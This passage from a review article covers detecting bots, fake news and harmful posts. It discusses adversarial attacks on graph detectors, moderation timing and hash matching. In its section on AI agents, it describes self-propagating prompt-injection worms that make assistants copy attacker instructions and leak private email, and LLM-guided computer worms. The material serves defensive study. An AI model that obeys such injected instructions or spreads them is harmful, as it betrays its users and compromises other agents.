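Because a graph neural network combines a node's value with those of its neighbours, an attacker can lower a fake story's value by having accounts with clean histories share it. In the earlier example, the story has a value of 0.8 and its four sharers average 0.8. If four accounts with clean histories, each with a value of 0.1, also share it, the neighbours' average falls to 0.45 and the story's new value to about 0.63, below the threshold of 0.7. If 100 users averaging 0.8 had already shared it, the same four accounts would lower its value only to 0.79.

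Wang and colleagues tested such attacks in 2023 on networks of Twitter users and the news stories they had shared. Their simulated attacker sees the whole network and every label, and knows the type of neural network but not its parameters. The attacker can make controlled accounts share more stories, but can't edit a story or delete an earlier share. The main experiments used an indirect attack, in which accounts that had already shared a fake story then shared others, including real news, to link the fake story with more credible ones.

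The attacker controlled three kinds of account. For stories checked by the site PolitiFact, there were 100 cheap bots that could each add one share, 50 partly automated accounts that could each add three, and 20 paid users with clean histories who could each add five, for a total of 350 new shares in a network with more than a million. For the celebrity news site Gossip Cop, the attacker could add 3,000 shares to about three million. The attacker chose which shares to add using reinforcement learning, which improves choices by trial and reward.

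After the attack, a graph convolutional network, a common type of detector, misclassified 92% of the targeted fake stories from PolitiFact and 64% of those from Gossip Cop. It takes a fixed weighted average of each node's neighbours, which a few additions can shift a long way. Two other types of network misclassified 33% and 28% of the PolitiFact targets, and 21% and 36% of the Gossip Cop targets. These figures include every target the detector got wrong. The detectors had error rates of 12–20% in ordinary tests, so some of the mistakes may have had nothing to do with the attack.

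As expected, the attack worked much less often on widely shared stories. When the attacker used only a few of the paid users, the detectors misclassified 14–30% of fake stories with fewer than ten shares and 2–6% of those with more than 100. The attack also made detectors label real stories as fake, which an attacker could use to get true stories suppressed. On Gossip Cop, the weakest network mislabeled 89% of the targeted real stories.

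In *ROBCTRL*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attack detectors that classify accounts by their links to other accounts. Their attacker sees everyone's posts, profile data and connections, and some of the labels, but doesn't know which type of neural network the platform uses, so it trains a substitute detector. The attacker can add links only between bots it controls and other accounts. Of the 200 bots, 50 have profiles that a generative model made by copying real users' data with small changes.

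The results depended heavily on how densely the accounts were connected:

| Data set | Links per account | New links allowed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 2.7 | 15% of existing links | 92–95% | 45–63% |
| MGTAB | 167 | 0.35% of existing links | 72–86% | 72–83% |

In Cresci-15, about 2,100 new links were enough, or roughly 11 for each bot. Yang and colleagues attribute the small effect on MGTAB to its density, since a few links make little difference to an account that has hundreds. That is plausible, but two of the six detectors were already no more accurate before the attack than a program that labels every account human, which would be right for about 73% of the labelled accounts in MGTAB.

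Sampling also helped on a larger, sparse network called TwiBot-20. A detector that uses only a random sample of each account's neighbours lost 1.4 points of accuracy, while one that learns how much weight to give each neighbour fell from 86% to 54%. Sampling did not help on Cresci-15, where the same sampling detector lost 39 points.

Both attacks assume more knowledge than most operators have, and neither takes the effect on reach into account. Adding a link is easy where following someone takes one click, and harder where the other person must accept. The new links can also create a pattern that a platform could look for. In Cresci-15, they enlarged the biggest connected group from 1,275 accounts to about 1,780. Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring what else a story's sharers do, because an indirect attack does not change the story itself.

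### Adaptive bots among real people

No one read the posts in those experiments. Kumar, La Gatta and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations*, put adaptive bots among people who could report them. The researchers recruited 225 people in the United States to use DartPost, an experimental social network, for at least half an hour a day over five days. Only 86 took part actively, 32 of them every day.

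The researchers added 80 bots, 20 for each of four campaigns. The campaigns promoted approval of the government's response to COVID-19, a 2% tax on fortunes above $50 million, a policy called "Medicare for all who want it", and the safety of genetically modified food. A separate program controlled each campaign, starting with five active bots and keeping 15 in reserve to replace any that the platform suspended.

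At each step, the controller examined the network and chose whether each bot should post with a certain sentiment, follow or like someone, stay quiet, or wake a reserve account. It received a reward when a bot gained a human follower or moved the opinions of people around it towards the campaign's position, and a penalty when the platform suspended a bot. The controllers had been trained on simulated users. DartPost's detector periodically scanned all 305 accounts for signs such as posting frequency and follower growth. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the controllers balanced influence against the risk of discovery in ways that were "nuanced and unexpected".

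At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected, with a bonus for accuracy. No one told them whether they were right. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues later analysed these reports as if they came from a detector.

Accounts that were reported more often were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of the accounts reported once, 63% of those reported twice and 86% of the seven reported four times. But nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots. People who liked and followed bots more often were better at identifying them, perhaps because they saw more of what the bots did. This is awkward for a defender, because the best reporters were also people the bots had reached.

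La Gatta and colleagues pooled the reports by weighting each one by the reporter's F1, and flagged an account when the total reached 0.533, the average reporter's F1. This gave an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.55 for flagging every account that anyone had reported. They calculated the weights using the correct answers from the same experiment, so a platform would have to learn who is reliable from earlier cases and might do worse. The bots had also been trained to evade an automatic detector and had never been trained against people.

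### Pretrained, retrained and combined detectors

La Gatta and colleagues compared the pooled reports with several detectors trained on older collections of bots, then with the same detectors retrained on accounts from DartPost. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of bots flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled human reports | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
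| BotBuster, pretrained | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| Llama 70B, before retraining | 0.494 | 0.475 | 0.484 |
| BotBuster, retrained | 0.567 | 0.675 | 0.606 |
| Llama 70B, retrained | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| Retrained detectors combined | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| Retrained detectors and human reports combined | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

BotBuster detects bots by combining models of an account's posts, profile and activity. Its pretrained version had an F1 of 0.856 on the older bots it was built to find. On DartPost, the highest F1 of any pretrained detector was 0.678, from a detector that labelled every account a bot.

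That useless detector was right 51% of the time, so bots made up about half the accounts in the test. The published accuracies for the pooled reports and the combined detectors are consistent with a test on the 80 bots and the 86 active participants, excluding the recruits who hardly used the site. The accuracies for most of the pretrained detectors fit a slightly smaller test, with about 76 people. With so many bots, flagging everybody gives a higher F1 than the pooled reports or BotBuster, so precision and recall are more informative here. People's accusations were correct more often than the pretrained detectors', but people missed almost half the bots.

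Retraining clearly helped, but the test conditions favored the detectors. The researchers trained each detector on four-fifths of the accounts and tested it on the rest, so the training data included labelled bots from the same campaigns. A platform would have such labels only after it had uncovered much of an operation. The bots also had no chance to respond to the retrained detectors.

Adding human reports to the combined detectors helped less than the table may suggest. By these figures, the combination found 54 of the 80 bots with or without the reports, and the reports reduced the number of people wrongly flagged from about 11 to about 8. La Gatta and colleagues give a higher F1, 0.801, for a method that takes votes from every possible group of people and detectors. But the precision and recall they report for it, 0.741 and 0.746, give an F1 of 0.743, so that result can't support the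 case for combining.

They also argue that people and detectors complement each other because the two hardly agreed on which accounts were bots. However, the pretrained detectors were close to guessing, which would itself produce little agreement. The better reason to combine signals is that an attacker has to defeat each one in a different way, as with the different checks on a text message. This experiment supports that reasoning only weakly, since the gain was about three accounts.

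Even the best combination wrongly flagged about 9% of the active participants, so people would still need to check its decisions.

### Evidence that arrives late

All these signals need some activity to work with. On the first day of the DartPost experiment, participants made only five reports, and all five were wrong. Their results improved on the second day and then stayed about the same, so they seem to have needed a day's exposure more than practice at spotting bots.

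La Gatta and colleagues also retrained the detectors each day on the accounts people had reported so far. The gains in F1 reached 20% for Llama on the fourth day, but its performance fell on the second and third days, when there were few reports and some were wrong. Retraining a detector on its own confident verdicts was less useful, and the effects ranged from a 3% gain to a 7% loss. Human reports can therefore keep a detector up to date without expert labels, once enough people have encountered the bots.

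Behavioural policies need the least activity to identify a troll. After only three recorded steps, Schneider and colleagues' table of frequencies scored 91.4%, compared with 74.2% for text. This was because trolls tended to open several threads in quick succession, while new users usually began by replying. With 50 steps, text rose to 89.7% and the gap narrowed to about five points. But an account's first post may spread before its third step, and how much that delay matters depends on how fast people forward the post.

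Graph detectors are weakest early in a story's spread. An attacker can most easily flip a detector's classification of a story when it has fewer than ten shares, which is also when a platform could stop it with the least harm done. Disposable accounts make detection harder. If an operator abandons each account after a single post, the detector has no account history to model and users have little time to report the account. The platform then has only the text and any timing or links that the accounts have in common.

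## How fast must detection act, among people and among AI agents?

While a platform waits for more evidence about a new post, more people see it, so a correct verdict can come too late to make much difference. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly 2.6 million public Facebook posts by news and entertainment pages drew engagement in the summer of 2023. A typical post received half of its likes, shares and comments within three hours, and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025).

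### What a delay costs

The half-life of a post is the time it takes to get half of the reach it will ever have. Suppose a post has a half-life of three hours and gets half of its remaining reach in every further three hours. Removing it after t hours then prevents this share of its reach:

2^(−t/3)

If a post would have reached 10,000 people, removing it after three hours, or one half-life, prevents it from reaching 5,000 of them (50%). Removing it after 24 hours, or eight half-lives, prevents it from reaching only about 40 (0.4%).

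Engagement with real posts declines more slowly than the curve in the example. On that curve, almost no engagement would remain after 48 hours, but the Facebook posts still had 16.5% of theirs to come. Late removal therefore prevents more engagement than you would estimate from the half-life alone, and any estimate of its value depends heavily on how much engagement arrives late.

Edelson and colleagues built a model to predict how much engagement removed posts would have received if Facebook had left them up. They found that removals prevented only 24–30% of the predicted engagement. Most of the removed posts were some kind of spam. The estimate reflects Facebook's slower removals, because the researchers checked English-language pages every six hours and Ukrainian and Russian ones every two. They could easily miss a post that Facebook removed within minutes, and they could not see one that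 it blocked at upload.

Engagement was also very uneven, with the top 1% of English posts receiving 58% of it. Reviewers who could check only one suspicious post in a hundred would cover about 1% of the engagement if they chose at random, and up to 58% if they knew in advance which posts would get the most. Nobody can predict that perfectly, but even a rough forecast should be better than reviewing posts in the order they arrive.

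### Is removal within a day soon enough?

Two studies appear to give opposite answers. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, conclude that removing harmful posts within 24 hours can work even on Twitter, where they put the half-life of a post at 24 minutes. They model a discussion as a self-exciting process, in which each post temporarily raises the rate of new posts, much as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. A harmful post directly produces n* further harmful posts on average, so n* is a reproduction number for posts. The share of these that are still to come after a delay Δ is

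(c/(c + Δ))^θ

Here c is a short waiting time, set at 30 seconds, and θ is larger when people forget a post sooner. This curve falls steeply at first and then has a long tail.

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022, with 479,051 posts about #climatescam and 278,899 about #americafirst or #americansfirst. For #climatescam, the typical n* was 0.75 and the typical half-life was 7.5 minutes, which makes θ about 0.25. With these values, about 14% of the direct responses to a post come after the first 24 hours. Removing the post at 24 hours lowers n* from 0.75 to 0.648, and the average number of harmful posts, including the original, falls from 4 to 2.84, which is the 29% reduction they report. For the nationalist hashtags, where n* was 0.44, the reduction was 13%. Removal prevents a larger share of harmful posts when content is more contagious, because each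 prevented post would have led to more of them.

The result depends on the long tail of response times. If responses halved every 7.5 minutes instead, removal after 24 hours, or nearly 200 half-lives, would achieve nothing. A long tail is realistic, as the Facebook data show, but this one may be too long. With the same numbers, about 6% of direct responses would come more than a month after a tweet, which seems high.

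Schneider and Rizoiu also assume that the platform removes every harmful descendant 24 hours after it appears. Most of the benefit comes from finding these descendants. If the platform removed only the original, the average would fall from 4 posts to 3.6, a reduction of 10% instead of 29%.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the public database in which platforms must record moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. For content that platforms removed as illegal in 2024, it estimates that the average time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

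They then simulated the spread of illegal posts among 10,006 accounts connected by about 1.8 million follower links from Twitter data. At each step, an account could post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing. Accounts were more likely to reshare posts that were appealing, recent and popular. The platform deleted each illegal post from every feed at once, after a random delay. When the average delay was under nine hours, illegal content fell by 95–100% on every measure. When it was one day, the number of people who saw any illegal content fell by about 60%. When it was more than 46 days, removal had almost no effect on how much illegal content was in circulation.

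So removal in about a day has a larger benefit in the pessimistic study than in the optimistic one. The two studies disagree about whether removal happens that soon. Schneider and Rizoiu assume removal 24 hours after posting and describe this as an EU requirement. Truong and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act sets no such deadline and only requires platforms to act "expeditiously". Older national laws did set a 24-hour limit for obviously illegal content. But a legal deadline can only cover the time after somebody reports a post, and platforms already say they usually respond to reports within a day. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the content.

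A one-day delay looks so effective in their simulation partly because removal times are random, so some posts come down much sooner than average. When removal times average 24 hours and vary as in the model, 22% of posts come down within six hours. With a half-life of three hours and no long tail, this prevents about 15% of reach, compared with 0.4% when every post stays up for exactly 24 hours.

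The measured delays are less alarming for some kinds of content than for others. On YouTube, the delay averaged 276 days for copyright cases, which made up 92% of the records, and 12 days for hate speech. On TikTok, it averaged one day for child endangerment and 54 for fraud. The simulation also treats every platform like Twitter, but Schneider and Rizoiu cite a half-life of 8.8 days for YouTube videos. At that pace, random removals averaging 12 days would still prevent about half of a video's engagement, while the same delay on Twitter would prevent very little.

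### How fast platforms act now

TikTok reports much faster removal than the audit found. In the second quarter of 2026, it removed 188.3 million videos, 92.7% of them within 24 hours of posting, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). TikTok's figure covers all videos removed for breaking its rules, whereas Truong and colleagues counted only content that platforms had labelled illegal, which is less than 1% of moderation decisions. The remaining 7.3% is still nearly 14 million videos that stayed up for more than a day. TikTok also reinstated about 6.3 million videos after appeals. The 92.7% figure excludes videos that TikTok never caught.

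Platforms produce these figures themselves, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found serious problems with the European data for late 2025. X reported handling nearly every item on the day it was posted, without any automation, which the paper calls implausible. Pinterest reported a median of 372 days between posting and decision. The platforms also had to report their automated systems' recall, the share of violations caught. Facebook reported 52%, and YouTube reported 0.15% for ordinary user content, so low that YouTube may have been measuring something else. If Facebook's figure is right, its systems miss nearly half of violations, however quickly they act on the rest.

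Several governments have set deadlines for removing content. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, describes a one-hour limit for terrorist content. India shortened its limit from 36 hours to three in February 2026 (Hairsine, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, 2026). In May, the US Federal Trade Commission began enforcing a 48-hour limit for intimate images shared without consent (FTC, 2026). The EU's code of conduct on hate speech is voluntary and covers review rather than removal (European Commission, *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct*, 2026).

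| Content | What starts the clock | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content, EU | An order from a national authority | 1 hour |
| Content illegal under Indian law | A request from the authorities | 3 hours |
| Intimate images, United States | A valid request from the victim | 48 hours |
| Hate speech, EU code | A notice from an approved monitor | Review of at least half within 24 hours |

In every case, the deadline runs from a notice, which may come long after most people have seen the post. A victim who reported an image the moment it appeared could still wait 48 hours, and by then an ordinary Facebook post has had more than four-fifths of its engagement. Removal can't undo that early spread, but it still matters to the victim because every later view does further harm.

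The strictest limit applies to very few items. Ecorys, a research consultancy, counted about 330 Dutch orders across 2024 and 2025 and found that hosting companies complied with nearly all within the hour. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) reports that German police issued 245 orders in 2025, down from 482 the year before, because companies were already removing more content after informal referrals.

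A test of the hate speech code in late 2025 covered more ordinary cases. Monitors sent 3,356 notices. Platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the reported content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). Every platform tested except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors. The European Commission notes that many of the errors seem to have occurred because monitors used the wrong reporting channel.

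Platforms handle reports from users without special status differently. The monitoring group digiQ found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content reported by ordinary users (INACH, *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*). TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up. TikTok's own median for reports of illegal hate speech was 3.05 hours in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. TikTok may have judged that much of digiQ's sample was legal. But a platform can also shorten its response time by rejecting reports quickly, so response times mean little without some measure of whether the decisions were right.

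Short deadlines give reviewers less time to get decisions right. Truong and colleagues note that France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with tight deadlines because platforms would have had to judge what was illegal without waiting for a court. FRA reports that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. Truong and colleagues suggest removing content immediately only in obvious cases and reducing the visibility of the rest until someone reviews it.

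Suppose a review takes six hours and the post has a half-life of three hours. Without any restriction, the post gets 75% of its reach before the decision. If the platform shows it to a quarter as many people during the review, that share falls to about 19%. A benign post can recover some of its audience when the platform lifts the restriction, unless its content was urgent.

### Copies and edited copies

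Removing a post does little to stop it spreading if people have already saved and reuploaded it. A platform can compare each upload with a list of items it has removed. The simplest way is to compare file hashes, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash is meant to stay nearly the same when an image still looks the same.

One simple kind of image hash shrinks an image to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. Making 64 comparisons gives a 64-bit hash. Saving the image at lower quality or making it slightly darker changes few of the bits. To check an upload, the platform counts the bits that differ from a hash on its list and declares a match if few enough differ. For video, it can compare the hashes of a series of frames.

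Cropping an image, adding a border, flipping it or filming it from another screen moves its contents into different squares. Many bits change, although a person would recognise the picture at once. Allowing more differences catches more of these copies but also matches more unrelated images. If bits were random, two unrelated images would differ in at most 10 of 64 bits about once in 100 million comparisons. With 1,000 images on the list, that would produce one false match per 100,000 uploads. Allowing up to 16 differences would raise the rate to nearly 4% of uploads. Real pictures resemble one another more than random bits do, so the true rates would be higher. Setting a detector's threshold involves the same problem, and an uploader can keep editing until the copy gets through.

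The best-known case is the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the attacker broadcast live on Facebook. Facebook said at the time that fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast and that the first report came 12 minutes after it ended. The original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. By then somebody had put a copy on a file-sharing site and posted a link to it elsewhere. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of these at upload, so about one in five got onto the site before being removed. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Screen recordings were especially hard to match, so it also began matching the soundtrack.

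Facebook removed the original quickly by the standards of any current deadline. But the copies caused most of the trouble, and the 4,000 views don't include views of them. The assumption that platforms find every descendant of a harmful post is weak here, because the removal system may treat an edited copy as a new item.

The American law on intimate images requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies" within the same 48 hours. Victims don't have to report each duplicate, according to the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*. On a literal reading, though, a cropped copy is not identical, so the victim would need to make a new request and wait again. The agency also encourages platforms to use hashing and to share hashes with a service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties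 under Take It Down Act*. Sharing helps other platforms find an image that one platform has already identified, but an altered copy that evades the hash on one platform can evade it on the others too.

### When the reader is an AI agent

People take time to open a message, read it and decide to pass it on. An AI agent that handles incoming messages automatically may do all of this in seconds. An item with a reproduction number of 1.6 reaches about 290 nodes on average after ten rounds of forwarding. A reviewer who needs three hours can stop it near the start if each round takes a day, but if rounds take a minute, all ten will be over long before the review is finished.

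The attack relies on prompt injection, in which text inside a message or document makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. In a self-propagating attack, the model's output includes another message that does the same to the next agent.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with email assistants in a study known as Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their results. The researchers tested the attack in a controlled setting with 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. A malicious email could make an assistant copy the harmful instructions into new emails and add private information from its user's mail. In one configuration, about one in five emails that an assistant generated compromised another assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant must send more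 than five such emails, on average, for the attack to keep growing.

The recipient didn't have to click on anything, but the assistant had to store the email automatically and later retrieve it while writing another one. The speed of the attack therefore depends on how often assistants write emails and which stored emails they retrieve. The experiment showed that the attack is feasible, but it did not document a worm spreading through public email systems.

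Cohen, Bitton and Nassi also built a detector, which looks for signs that an assistant is copying its input into its output. They reported that it caught every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate ones. At that rate, an office whose assistants handle 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get 150 false alarms daily. Checking for copying makes sense because a worm has to reproduce itself to spread. But ordinary replies also quote earlier messages, and if an attacker could get agents to reword the instructions at each step, the copies would be harder to recognise, as edited images are.

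In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) found that systems of several language models working together on a task are highly susceptible to messages that copy themselves from agent to agent, even when the agents don't share all their communications. Their defence labels messages from other agents, so that a model is less likely to mistake them for its user's instructions. This labelling significantly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards.

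### Cleaning up faster than agents make contact

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated chats between random pairs of agents, in groups of up to a million agents that could read images and text. A single malicious image in one agent's memory was enough to infect almost all of them with no further action by the attacker. The number of infected agents grew exponentially at first.

Gu and colleagues also derived a condition for stopping the spread. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer, and the infection passes from an infected questioner to a clean agent that answers. Let c be the infected share of agents, β the probability that such a contact infects the clean agent, and γ the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The change in c from one round to the next is

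βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. A clean agent has about a c/2 chance of being the one that answers an infected questioner, and it then becomes infected with probability β. The second term counts recoveries. When few agents are infected, each one infects about β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, which gives a reproduction number of β/(2γ). The infection dies out if

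β ≤ 2γ

and otherwise settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/β.

Suppose β is 0.8. If 10% of infected agents recover in each round, the infection settles at 75% of the population. To eliminate it, 40% would have to recover in each round, which means an agent would stay infected for 2.5 rounds on average. The defender therefore has about two and a half days to find and clean each infected agent if agents talk once a day, or two and a half minutes if they talk once a minute.

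Detection can help by blocking infectious messages or by finding infected agents sooner. A filter that stops three-quarters of infectious contacts lowers β from 0.8 to 0.2, which gives the defender ten rounds to clean up instead of 2.5. Filtering is probably more practical for fast networks, because a filter can check a message before an agent reads it, whereas finding an infected agent means inspecting its memory or waiting for it to misbehave. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition.

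Their agents all used LLaVA-1.5, a model now several generations old, so how easily they became infected is weak evidence of how easily current agents would. The condition applies whatever the model, but it assumes that agents are paired at random. A network with hubs, whether of agents or people, would be harder to protect unless the defender concentrated on the hubs.

### What 2026 has added

Newer experiments test software closer to what people use. *AgentWorm* describes an attack on OpenClaw, an agent program with more than 40,000 active instances. According to the paper, earlier attacks of this kind stopped when an assistant no longer retrieved the malicious message, whereas this one persisted in the agents it reached. Infected agents then almost never recover on their own, so γ in Gu and colleagues' condition depends almost entirely on how fast somebody cleans them.

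*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. On average, 31.2% of the injections succeeded, and four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2%. If a compromised agent wrote once to each of the other five and those rates applied to every message, the average number of new infections would fall from 1.56 to 0.21, so an attack that could have grown would soon stop. This calculation is only a rough guide, because not every attack in the test was designed to copy itself. An attacker would also choose the kind that worked best, which could still succeed often even if the average is low.

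A computer worm can also use a language model even if its victims don't run one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) demonstrates a program that finds weaknesses in other machines, breaks in and copies itself, guided by a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The paper calls this "a present capability". The problem of altered copies applies here too, because the model adapts the attack to each target, and a defender who has recorded one intrusion may not recognise the next. The proposed countermeasures include detecting such worms, using the same technique to find and patch weaknesses first, and isolating parts of a network so that an intruder can't spread between them.

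Delay, like isolation, gives defenders more time to act. The operator of a network of agents can hold messages before delivery, which would be hard to impose on people talking to each other. If every message waited an hour, the ten rounds that took ten minutes would take ten hours, long enough for a person to intervene. But a legitimate task that needed 20 exchanges between agents would then take 20 hours. A more tolerable rule would hold only messages that cross between organisations or ask an agent to contact others.

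## Which defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Acting quickly on an item helps only if the detector still recognises it after the attacker has changed it. The most common way to prepare for this is to generate altered items in advance and train the detector on them.

### Retraining on evasive examples

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turn this idea into a loop. The defender trains a detector on ordinary data, then computes how an attacker would best alter each malicious item to get past the detector. The defender adds the altered items to the training data alongside the originals and trains again. The loop ends when the simulated attacker produces no new alterations, which took 5 to 20 rounds in the experiments. With the loan advertisement, the first round might add the "re.fin.ance" version and the second a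 version that also disguises "mortgage".

Vorobeychik writes the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ with c(δ) ≤ ε of loss(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the detector's parameters, xᵢ is a training item with label yᵢ, δ is a change to the item, c(δ) is the cost of that change, and ε is the attacker's budget. The inner maximum finds the change that makes the detector most wrong, and the outer minimum picks the parameters that do best against such changes. In spam filtering, δ is zero for legitimate messages.

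When the loop ends, the training data contain the simulated attacker's best changes against the final detector. The detector's loss on those data is therefore at least as large as its loss when that attacker alters the original training items, so if the first is low, the second is too. But the guarantee fails if a real attacker finds better changes than the simulation did, and finding the best change is NP-hard in many models.

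*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) solves the defender's problem exactly for yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a word. It writes the attacker's best reply into the defender's problem as constraints. There are too many possible attacks to list, so the method starts with a few, solves the problem, computes the best attacks on the resulting detector, adds those, and solves again. Against simulated attackers it clearly beat an ordinary support vector machine and Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter, but it could handle only dozens of features. The retraining loop handled thousands, and on Enron emails with 30 features it did nearly as well as the exact method. It also held up when the attacker's behaviour differed in several ways from what the defender had assumed.

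Li and Vorobeychik also question the usual way of measuring changes, which counts replacing a word with a synonym as two changes, one removal and one addition, although the meaning stays the same. The error rates of ordinary filters rose sharply when simulated spammers could swap a word, with little penalty, for one that differed by up to two letters. Allowing three or four letters raised the error rates further.

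Retraining prepares a detector for the simulated attacks and similar ones. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) measures this for detectors that identify which language model wrote a text. A simple classifier was 99.3–99.8% accurate when its training data included every kind of rewriting in the test. When the researchers left out one of the four kinds, accuracy on the missing kind averaged 95.7%, but it was only 83.4% when the missing kind was changes of style. Tian and Rizoiu's training against ten simulated agents covers more strategies, but all of them come from one simulation.

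### Features the attacker cannot give up

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found a much larger failure in detectors of malicious PDF files. Their main attack, EvadeML, alters real files and runs each one in an isolated system to check that it still does harm. They attacked two detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, with 100 malicious files and counted how many attempts each detector stopped:

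| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on EvadeML's altered files | 96% | 98% |
| Retrained on simulated feature changes | 62% | 70% |
| The same simulation, with conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

The simulation changed the detector's features directly, without checking that a real file with those features would still work. To correct this, Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the attack. An example is the part of a PDF that launches the malicious code. Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 were conserved. The simulated attacker had to leave these alone but could change everything else.

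Tong and colleagues then tested the detectors against MalGAN, an attack that disguises malware by adding features of harmless files. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML's files stopped none of these attempts, while those trained with conserved features stopped all of them. The researchers did not build actual PDFs for MalGAN, though adding content to a PDF is feasible.

Conserved features don't always best separate malicious files from benign ones. Many malicious PDFs have no author's name, which helps a detector until attackers add one. A standard statistical method chose eight features for SL2013, and only three of them were conserved. Some conserved features are also common in benign files. A detector that used only conserved features stopped every EvadeML attempt, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of 4%. Conserved features therefore work better as a limit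 on the simulated attacker than as a detector's only features.

Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments could be conserved features in spam. But they are conserved only while the fraud depends on them, and conversational emails can defraud people without either. The copying that a worm must do to spread between AI agents may be a better example.

### Guarantees against small changes

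Certified robustness replaces simulated attacks with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter how the detector classifies an item. One way to get such a proof is to run the detector on many incomplete copies of the item and use the most common result.

Suppose a message has 100 words, the detector sees a random 10 of them in each copy, and it classifies 75% of the copies as spam. If an attacker replaces one word, only 10% of the copies contain the replacement, so at least 65% are still classified as spam. Replacing two words affects about 19% of the copies, which leaves at least 56%. Replacing three affects about 27%, so a spam majority is no longer guaranteed. The proof therefore covers any two replacements, even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. The drawbacks are that each verdict is based on only ten words and the service must run the detector many times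 for every message.

The guarantee offers little protection against paraphrases. "Refinance your mortgage" and "cut what you pay on your home loan" share only the word "your", so a certificate for two changes in a hundred words doesn't cover this rewording. The limit also includes changes that no attacker would want, such as adding a "not" that can reverse a sentence's meaning. Malware has the same problem. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker can add a lot of inactive code without affecting what a program does, whereas removing one small tag can disable it.

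A defender could certify a detector against synonym swaps from a fixed list, but the guarantee wouldn't cover other rewrites. Covering every paraphrase would require a mathematical definition of "same meaning". Vorobeychik notes that representing words as numbers that reflect their meaning helps with single words but is still inadequate for whole sentences.

A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict stays the same. A detector that flags everything is perfectly robust and useless.

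### Rewriting by language models

Language models can change nearly every word of a message without changing its point, so guarantees that cover only small changes offer little protection against them. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) reports that every detector tested caught fewer phishing emails after a language model had rephrased them, although the drop was smaller for detectors built on language models. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites one study in which accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. It cites another in which training on altered emails raised a phishing detector's F1 from 0.862 to 0.917.

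In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), the language model Llama 2 recognised slightly more of the altered spam text messages (96.4–98.2%) than of the originals (94.9%), possibly because the alterations made the messages look more suspicious. But the comparison covers only spam, so a model that flagged nearly everything would also do well on it.

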